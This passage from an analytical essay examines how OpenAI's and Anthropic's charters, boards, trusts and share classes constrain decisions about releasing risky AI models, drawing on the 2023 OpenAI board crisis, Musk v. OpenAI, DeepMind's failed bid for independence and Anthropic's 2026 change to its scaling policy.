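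These were decisions about safety on any natural reading. But the rule binds directors, and no public evidence shows that any director knew about them at the time. A charter's rules for how the board decides have little effect on decisions that never reach the board.

### The OpenAI Charter of 2018

The OpenAI Charter contains a more specific promise than either company's purpose clause. Dario Amodei wrote most of the charter before he left to co-found Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In its stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promises to help a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it. The clause suggests a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival will build artificial general intelligence within two years, and leaves the details to later agreements. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival's values and prospects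 qualified.

OpenAI's Charter had little legal force when the company published it in 2018, much like "Don't Be Evil", the motto in Google's 2004 prospectus. It has slightly more now. One of the Delaware attorney general's conditions is that the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California attorney general obtained a promise to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use.

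The memorandum is a contract, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. But a judge seems unlikely to issue an order to stop competing on the basis of a promise to publish some principles.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still holds to the clause and to describe how it would carry it out.

### A profitable model with a small chance of mass harm

Suppose no law forbids a company from releasing a finished AI model, and its board learns that the release would add $20 billion to the company's value but have a 0.1% chance of killing a very large number of people.

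| | Ordinary company | PBC | Charter that ranks safety above profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the board withhold the model? | Yes, for a business reason | Yes, for the sake of the people at risk | Yes |
| Must it withhold the model? | No | No, but it must weigh the danger | Only if it concludes that release would not serve the mission |
| Can a court make it release the model? | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
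| Can a court make it withhold the model? | Not through fiduciary duties | Only if shareholders sue and defeat the directors' protection | Possibly, if the directors took profit into account |

The board of an ordinary corporation and the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can reach the same decision about a danger to the public, but they would record different reasons for it. The ordinary board has to describe the danger as one to the company, which is awkward when the company expects to gain from taking the risk. The PBC board can write down that it acted to protect the public, and that record helps it in court.

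Under a rule like OpenAI's, the directors may not weigh the $20 billion in their decision. They may still release the model if they believe that its benefits to humanity outweigh the danger, or that a less careful competitor will release something similar next month. They may also consider profit indirectly, if they sincerely think that the mission needs the revenue. A judge could look for evidence that the directors considered shareholders' returns, but would struggle to show that they had misjudged what is good for humanity.

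A stricter charter could forbid the release of any model that the board finds to have more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing mass deaths. The board would then have to withhold this model. Directors would also have a reason not to ask for an estimate of the risk, unless the charter made someone else responsible for estimating it.

### How much to settle in advance

The experts in the Associated Press article thought that Anthropic's arrangements left it wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Gadinis said that the trust had limited power to hold the company to its mission, since it does not control everyday decisions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test to come when the public benefit became costly. She also doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit.

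Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. This makes directors' leeway matter more, because a director who agrees can count almost any profitable release as a benefit to humanity. Anthropic did warn investors that its board might not resolve conflicts in their favour, as CNA reported. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

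One objection to specifying in a charter how directors must decide particular matters is that nobody can list those decisions in advance. Anthropic says the public benefit corporation form gives its board "legal latitude", and its prospectus mentions preserving flexibility in case circumstances change, though in a passage about what happens if the trust's shares disappear. OpenAI's experience partly supports the objection. Its safety policy is much easier to amend than a charter, but in September 2026, when the policy was 17 months old, it still specified no safeguards for a model with critical capabilities, although OpenAI had just classified one that way. A charter clause written in 2021 would probably have been even more out of date.

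This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into a charter, but a weaker one against ranking the directors' priorities, because nobody has to predict specific safety decisions to write a rule like OpenAI's, which excludes profit from them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes only the ordinary duty to balance.

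## Giving control of the board to a nonprofit or a trust

Even directors who must weigh the public's safety have a reason to favor whoever can remove them. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that becoming a public benefit corporation had solved only part of the problem, because its directors could consider the public but still answered only to stockholders. Many companies also pay directors in stock, which gives them another reason to put shareholders' returns first.

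OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to change this by giving the power to elect directors to people who don't profit personally from the company. In the earlier example, a release adds $20 billion to a company's value and has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. An investor with 1% of the shares gains $200 million if the board approves it, and therefore has a reason to replace directors who refuse. A trustee without shares has no financial reason to favour the release, though she may still do so because she underestimates the danger or trusts the managers too much.

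OpenAI started as a charity and added investors later. Anthropic started as a company with investors and added a trust.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation. It had no shareholders, so nobody could take a profit out of it, and its directors chose their own successors.

Donations did not cover the cost of computing power, so in 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The cap also weakened the incentive to take large risks, since investors would gain nothing from growth beyond it.

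OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the subsidiary directly and could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority, as it briefly did with Sam Altman in 2023. It had also reserved the right to govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company built. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept it off the market.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the nonprofit into a separate charity for health, education and science, with a minority stake in the company and no special control over it. After a public campaign and long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a different recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board. It lost the right to govern AGI and its claim to profits above the caps (Not For Private Gain, *Statement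 on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

### The Foundation's stake and its special shares

The Foundation received 26% of the company's equity, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a fair exchange for the profits above the old caps, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms of the caps or the warrant.

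The stake gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company whose directors it chooses. The Foundation's directors can't keep the money for themselves, but they have committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, and the share price affects how much more they can give. If the release in the example went ahead, the Foundation's stake would gain $5.2 billion. A director could sincerely believe that this money would do more good than a six-month delay.

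Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant made this worse by rewarding the Foundation for fast growth. It took the condition to be a tenfold rise in the share price at any point within 15 years. But OpenAI's wording, "after 15 years", suggests that only the price at the end of the period counts. If so, the warrant gives the Foundation much less reason to push for fast growth.

The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds Class N, and only the Foundation's board can give up those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's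 written approval to sell itself, to issue more Class N shares or, with an exception for some Class B shares, to create other shares that vote on directors. Without this requirement, the company could weaken the Foundation's control by giving votes to someone else.

The Foundation has less control over removing directors than over appointing them. The memorandum gives it the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word about removal. Not For Private Gain found that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

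The Foundation's 26% stake makes it harder for other shareholders to remove directors. If the Foundation votes all its ordinary shares against a removal, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and need 66.7%, so about nine out of ten of their votes must favor removal. If the Foundation had sold its stake, they would need only two out of three. Even if they removed directors they thought too cautious, they could not choose the replacements, and the Foundation could appoint equally cautious ones.

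Bigger changes would need the cooperation of the Foundation or the state. As with a change of mission, the Foundation must notify the attorney general before it agrees to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but the state can't veto the change itself. Both parties can also agree in writing to end the memorandum. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure made a share offering difficult. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after a listing.

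### The same people on both boards

The Foundation can supervise the company only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company's directors, and they are nearly all the same people. In early September 2026, the only director who did not sit on both boards was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. Altman, the company's chief executive, sits on both, so he helps run the charity that is supposed to oversee him.

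Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if the directors who sit on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them would be "effectively meaningless". Even conscientious directors would struggle to keep track of which board they were acting for. As Foundation directors they owe their duties to the mission and the public, but as company directors they must also weigh shareholders' returns, except on safety and security issues.

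OpenAI had the two boards overlap to avoid fragmented governance, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*. This concern is reasonable, because two separate boards could give the chief executive contradictory instructions, and charity directors who never attended the company's meetings would know little about its models. Directors who sit on both boards hear everything discussed at the company's board meetings.

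California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not require separate boards. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that safety would come first. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said the commitments she had won included the Foundation's continued "control and oversight", according to Delaware News.

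The memorandum deals with the overlap in smaller ways. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their different duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. Most of the company's directors must also be independent of it, though its board decides who counts as independent.

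The memorandum also required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalisation, by 28 October 2026. After ten months, OpenAI had not named one and had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain objected that both men run companies that are important OpenAI customers.

In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. His appointment can meet the requirement only if he stays off the company's board. Even then, it might not meet a strict reading of the requirement, because the memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director. That wording suggests that someone already serving in 2025 should give up their seat on the company's board.

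The critics' argument is stronger. Sharing information doesn't require nearly every director to sit on both boards, since Kolter's right to attend meetings gives the Foundation the same information without giving him a duty to shareholders. Having a few more directors in his position would be only a small burden on the company.

### How Anthropic's trust came to elect a majority

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust into their first investment agreement in 2021, but did not plan for it to choose a director until 2023. In the meantime, they had lawyers look for weaknesses in it. Under the final version, the trust could elect more directors as time passed and the company raised money. It elected one of five directors in late 2023, and now elects four of seven.

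Anthropic wanted the change to be gradual so that it could correct mistakes. It also thought that a young company works better with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to present it as an example for others to follow.

The trust is meant to have five trustees. The company's board chose the original five after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development organisations; Zach Robinson, who ran a charity in the effective altruism movement; and Christiano. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic later added that they elect them "in consultation with Anthropic".

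The legal duty of Anthropic's trustees is weaker than the trust's reputation suggests. They must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the same three interests that its directors must balance. A trustee may therefore accept some risk to the public for profit. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, have a legal duty to advance its mission.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

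Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
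| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

Holders of Class N shares control the board at OpenAI but have no say in who sits on it at Anthropic. Amazon and Alphabet together hold about two-thirds of Anthropic's non-voting stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally converts to Class A stock, which carries votes.

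The single Class F share decides any general vote, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Each remaining founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the company's votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, at the end of September. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $141 billion, or a little over 9% of the company.

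Class F will disappear once most of the founders have left. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with only one group elected each year. Companies have used staggered boards like this to resist hostile takeovers. If the groups had two, two and three directors, a buyer who won every available seat would need two annual elections to gain a majority. No buyer could win a majority as long as the trust elects most of the directors, so staggering mainly matters if the trust loses its shares.

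A staggered board could also protect directors from the trust itself. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for misconduct or a similar cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. The trust would need such an exception to remove a director simply because it disagreed with her about a release.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's main weakness, which Anthropic disclosed in 2023, is that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this arrangement a "failsafe" for an untested design. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the figures.

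*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few large investors could together reach the threshold for overruling the trustees, the trustees would have power only as long as they didn't use it against those investors. Shortly before the share offering, a Harvard law paper described by Fortune raised the same problem, but still considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

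The share offering has changed who might overrule the trust. Amazon and Alphabet, the investors critics worried about most, now hold non-voting stock. Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. That would be a serious weakness, because the founders include the chief executive and the president. The trust would then not protect the public from the company's managers, although it would still protect those managers from investors.

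The cover of the prospectus is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading but does not confirm it. The cover excludes the trust's directors from Class F's votes, so the founders' 50.1% does not let them choose those directors. Any power to overrule the trust must come from a separate provision. According to the cover, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which implies exceptions. Employees also get votes on "certain limited matters", which the cover does not name. Anthropic presumably had some important question in mind when it created a class of employee shares with no financial rights and very few votes. Changing the trust is an obvious candidate, but that is an inference.

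How easily the founders could win such a vote depends on the threshold and on whose votes count. If Class F counts in full, the founders would need a third of everyone else's votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, half to reach 75%, and 70% to reach 85%. Outside investors could not reach any of these thresholds without the founders, so counting Class F would protect the trust from investors acting alone, but it would also make it easier for the founders to win.

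The founders and the trust can probably each block a charter amendment. The trust's four directors can refuse to propose one, and the founders can vote it down. As long as nobody overrules the trust, Anthropic could therefore give up its PBC status only if both agreed.

### When the chief executive refuses to stop a release

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation wants to stop the company from releasing a model, and the chief executive refuses. The Foundation and the board could act in this order:

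1. The Foundation's safety committee orders the company to halt the release. It may do so even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and the company has to respect the order under a contract with the Foundation.
2. If the chief executive ignores the order, the company's board instructs him to comply. An ordinary majority is normally enough.
3. If he still refuses, the board dismisses him. This takes two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, under bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025.
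4. If too few directors vote to dismiss him, the Foundation removes some of those who voted against it, and the company's board votes again.

Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes the two-thirds rule to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

Suppose the company's board consists of the chief executive and nine outside directors. All ten also sit on the Foundation's board, along with two people who serve only there. If five of the nine outside directors vote to dismiss the chief executive, the vote fails because they need six.

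The dispute then moves to the Foundation's board, where a simple majority normally decides. The five have the support of the two Foundation-only directors and win by seven votes to five. They remove two of their four opponents from the company's board. The five who want to dismiss the chief executive now make up more than two-thirds of the seven remaining outside directors. Without the two Foundation-only directors, the Foundation's vote would have tied five to five, and the chief executive would have kept his job.

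Four of the nine outside directors can therefore delay his dismissal, but preventing it takes half of the Foundation's board. The other shareholders cannot do much in time. They would need a two-thirds vote to remove a few directors, and the Foundation would fill the empty seats. If the Foundation's directors let commercial reasons stop them from acting, an attorney general could sue them for neglecting their duty to the mission.

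At Anthropic, the trustees would start with less direct authority:

1. The trustees ask the chief executive and the board to stop the release. They cannot order it themselves.
2. The four directors whom the trust elected outvote the other three and tell the chief executive to stop.
3. If he refuses, the same four dismiss him, assuming the bylaws require only an ordinary majority.
4. If one of the four sides with the chief executive, the vote fails by four to three. The trustees then replace that director, and the board votes again.

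A single director can delay this until the trustees replace her. If the trustees decide by simple majority, any three of the five can force or block the replacement.

The founders could not use Class F to stop these votes, because it gives them no say over the trust's four directors. They could stop the votes with an override if they had time to organise one and if Mowshowitz is right that the employees' support would be enough. Employees might well give that support, since most would own stock and some would probably agree with the chief executive about the model.

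After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, saying that it could. At the time, the trust had elected only one of five directors. It now elects four of seven, so its formal powers support Hadfield's view.

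A chief executive can release a model in minutes, while any of these votes could take days. A late vote can still help when the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but the vote would be useless if the company had published the model for anyone to download or the harm had already happened.

### What kind of people should hold the power

The people best able to judge whether the chief executive or the worried staff are right about the model have usually worked for these companies. Christiano, for example, is one of the people who know most about the subject, and he has unusually close ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. He led research on making language models safe at OpenAI, left to start his own research organisation, became a trustee at Anthropic and now has a role at OpenAI again.

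Anthropic has mostly chosen trustees with broader experience. Shah, who now chairs the trust, comes from global health, and a later appointee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is a lawyer and former judge. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such experience may be enough for choosing directors, since a sensible outsider can often tell whether a board is asking hard questions. It is poorly suited to the scenario above, where the trustees would have to decide within days whether a technical warning was serious enough to justify dismissing people.

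They would also have to hear about the warning. Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, but a new model does not necessarily count as one. At OpenAI, Kolter gets the same information as the company's board. But he and the other directors work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

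Trustees with more expertise would probably be worth some loss of independence, as long as they held no shares in the company and had no job waiting there. Old friendships may make a trustee reluctant to act, but one who can't follow the argument will have to rely on the managers she is supposed to check.

### Trustees who choose each other

Investors can't elect friendlier trustees, because the trustees choose their own successors. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily correct a bad choice. Over time the trustees may pick people like themselves, or people whom Anthropic's managers find agreeable, since the trustees consult the company. Denmark's industrial foundations, many of which control large companies, provide a much longer record of whether boards of this kind drift from their original purpose.

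One-year terms add to the pressure on a trustee who disagrees with the others. If three of the five find her difficult, they can replace her within a year without giving a reason. Longer terms would make dissent safer, though they would also protect a trustee who neglected the job.

Small boards also have trouble with vacancies. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, and the trust did not replace either quickly. For a while it had three members, so two people could have made its decisions. Anthropic could reduce this problem by announcing every departure and setting a deadline for filling the empty seat.

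Secrecy makes these arrangements harder to judge. When *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* appeared, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how many votes would overrule the trustees or how the trustees made decisions. If such a trust never removes a director, the trustees may be satisfied with the board, or they may know that stockholders would overrule them. OpenAI has not published the document that sets out its safety committee's authority either. However, its memorandum with an attorney general is public and gives that official the right to ask questions. Anthropic has no equivalent agreement with any attorney general.

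Anthropic has little reason to worry that publishing the threshold would tell a hostile group exactly how many votes it needed, because the founders now hold 50.1% of the votes. The worry made some sense when a few investors held most of them.

### The founders as a shield and as a danger

Without Class F, ordinary investors would elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. They could also pass resolutions demanding faster growth, and might eventually gather enough votes to abolish the trust. Anthropic's answer is that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI. Power is also safer when four of seven people must agree to use it than when one person holds it, as Musk does at SpaceX.

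The founders do profit from the company, however. Dario Amodei owns about 1.3% of it, so the $20 billion release would make him about $260 million richer. He and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If he keeps that promise, he would still gain $52 million, and his reputation and life's work would still be tied to the company.

Founder control also lets founders overrule shareholders who worry about safety. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls. For years the company resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Anthropic's outside shareholders also cannot win a vote on a safety proposal unless the founders agree with them.

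In Anthropic's structure, Class F is most useful if the pressure to take risks comes from investors, and the trust is most useful if it comes from the founders. The trust only helps, though, if the founders cannot overrule it. Anthropic could make clear that they cannot by publishing the threshold for changing the trust and excluding Class F from the vote. That would give investors more power to abolish the trust, so the threshold for their votes would need to be very high.

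The founders' control is also strongest now, while they are all still at the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough of them have left. Anthropic said in 2023 that outside checks become more important as a company's effects on society grow. If transformative AI arrives while most of the founders are still there, the company will make its most dangerous decisions before the trust has its full influence.

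## Whether formal powers hold against money, staff and competition

A board with the right to stop a release may still be unable to stop it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For a board, real authority includes the power to have its decision carried out. The third premise of the argument for reform, that governance changes what companies decide, fails if a board has only formal authority when a lot of money is at stake.

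In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from information. Applied to a company, the board and the chief executive each try to find out which of several projects is best. The board succeeds with probability *E* and the chief executive with probability *e*. A board that knows the answer chooses for itself. A board that doesn't know approves whatever an informed chief executive proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The chief executive therefore makes the real decision with probability:

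(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose a part-time board learns enough to judge 20% of important decisions, and the chief executive learns enough to judge 90%. The board has the right to make every decision, but the chief executive in effect makes the 72% that only the chief executive can judge (90% of the remaining 80%). This matters little if both want the same things. If they don't, more legal rights for the board won't change the 72%, but a few expert staff of its own might.

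OpenAI's directors lacked information in 2023, and they also depended on people who could undo a decision by leaving. The model leaves out this second problem.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board consisted of three employees (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three outside directors (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley).

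On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's sworn testimony in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these qualified.

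That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he could not say what they were.

On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, offered to hire Altman and Brockman. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them.

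Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Many of the employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) reports that outside investors started pulling out of these purchases during the crisis and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Employees therefore had good reason to fear in November that they would get nothing for their shares. After Altman returned, a sale went through at a company valuation of $80 billion, about 2.8 times the $29 billion of the year before.

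Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

### What the directors knew

Toner testified that no single act led to Altman's dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told her (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E*, the probability that the board was informed, was low, and the chief executive had some control over it.

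The directors relied heavily on a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at the outside directors' request. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her account with several of the people it named, and testified that doing so "didn't occur to me". He also did not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to those people. One allegation was about GPT-4 Turbo and the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

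Murati supported part of the memo in video testimony, saying that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman denied being dishonest. He also testified that the board had given him little justification for dismissing him (Quartz, 2026).

The directors misjudged the staff too. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, although he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting for most directors to be "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

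After Altman's return, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. According to OpenAI's published summary, the directors had acted within their discretion but without a full inquiry, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

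OpenAI did not publish the underlying evidence with that summary, and Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But trust and safety are harder to separate than the finding suggests. McCauley said the board's weak oversight worried her because the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Directors can't judge whether a model is safe if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about it.

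### How Musk v. OpenAI ended

Most of this testimony became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose in order to enrich themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked for $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) noted that a separate question, whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law, remained open.

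The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the expert witnesses disagreed about its conduct. David Schizer, testifying for Musk, said a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he assumed Musk's lawyers could prove this had happened with GPT-4 Turbo, the episode Sutskever knew about only second-hand. Two other law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, saw no problem with the for-profit company OpenAI had formed in partnership with Microsoft.

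### A failed structure or a badly used one

Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could vote them out. The directors lost because the staff could leave, taking their skills with them, and had somewhere to go. The directors could either give in or keep legal control of an organisation with almost no employees. If this fully explains the outcome, the governance structure failed, and more careful directors would also have lost.

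There is also a good case that the directors wasted a real power. They had not tested their evidence, given a reason that employees could judge, or prepared a successor who would hold the company together. They replaced their first interim chief executive within two days, while she was exchanging messages with Altman about how things were going. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Because the directors had explained so little, many employees had no other account of events.

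Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid. If the directors had questioned a dozen employees, Altman would probably have found out. If they had published their evidence, they might have exposed Murati, who still worked at the company. And a board can't prepare the staff for its chief executive's departure if it has to keep the decision secret from him.

The staff also had motives other than money. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares. He said he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Others may have signed for the same reason, out of loyalty to Altman, or because nearly all their colleagues had. Documented evidence of a serious danger might have changed some of their minds.

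The directors' legal position still gave them some leverage in the negotiations. Altman returned without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024, and accepted an investigation. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, remained a director.

Both explanations are partly right. The directors made several mistakes, and the money and Microsoft's offer left them little room for any. The crisis is also better evidence about dismissing a popular chief executive than about delaying a model. Employees might complain about a six-month delay without resigning, because it would cost them much less than the collapse of the company. But the board's weaker powers, such as ordering a delay, depend partly on its power to dismiss a chief executive who ignores its orders.

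### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders, by contrast, had valuable skills but no formal control over their company once they sold it to Google in 2014. As part of the sale, they got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never announced who sat on the ethics board.

For several years afterwards, the founders negotiated for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a status like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023, with ChatGPT threatening its search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

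DeepMind's founders could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff later did, but Google would have kept the company, its patents and its computers. DeepMind also depended on Google for money. Its 2019 accounts show that Google's parent company waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Google therefore had little reason to give up control.

The founders still had some power after the failure. Demis Hassabis, one of them, now runs the merged laboratory and probably has more influence over Google's AI than he would have from outside. But he holds almost all of this authority in practice rather than by formal right, and Alphabet's management can take it away. A founder who wants legal protection for a company's mission has the most bargaining power before the sale.

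### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its most important safety commitment without a public fight. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, based the safeguards a model needed on the dangers it posed. The company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks.

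Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models. The company also said that governments had been slow to act, and that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

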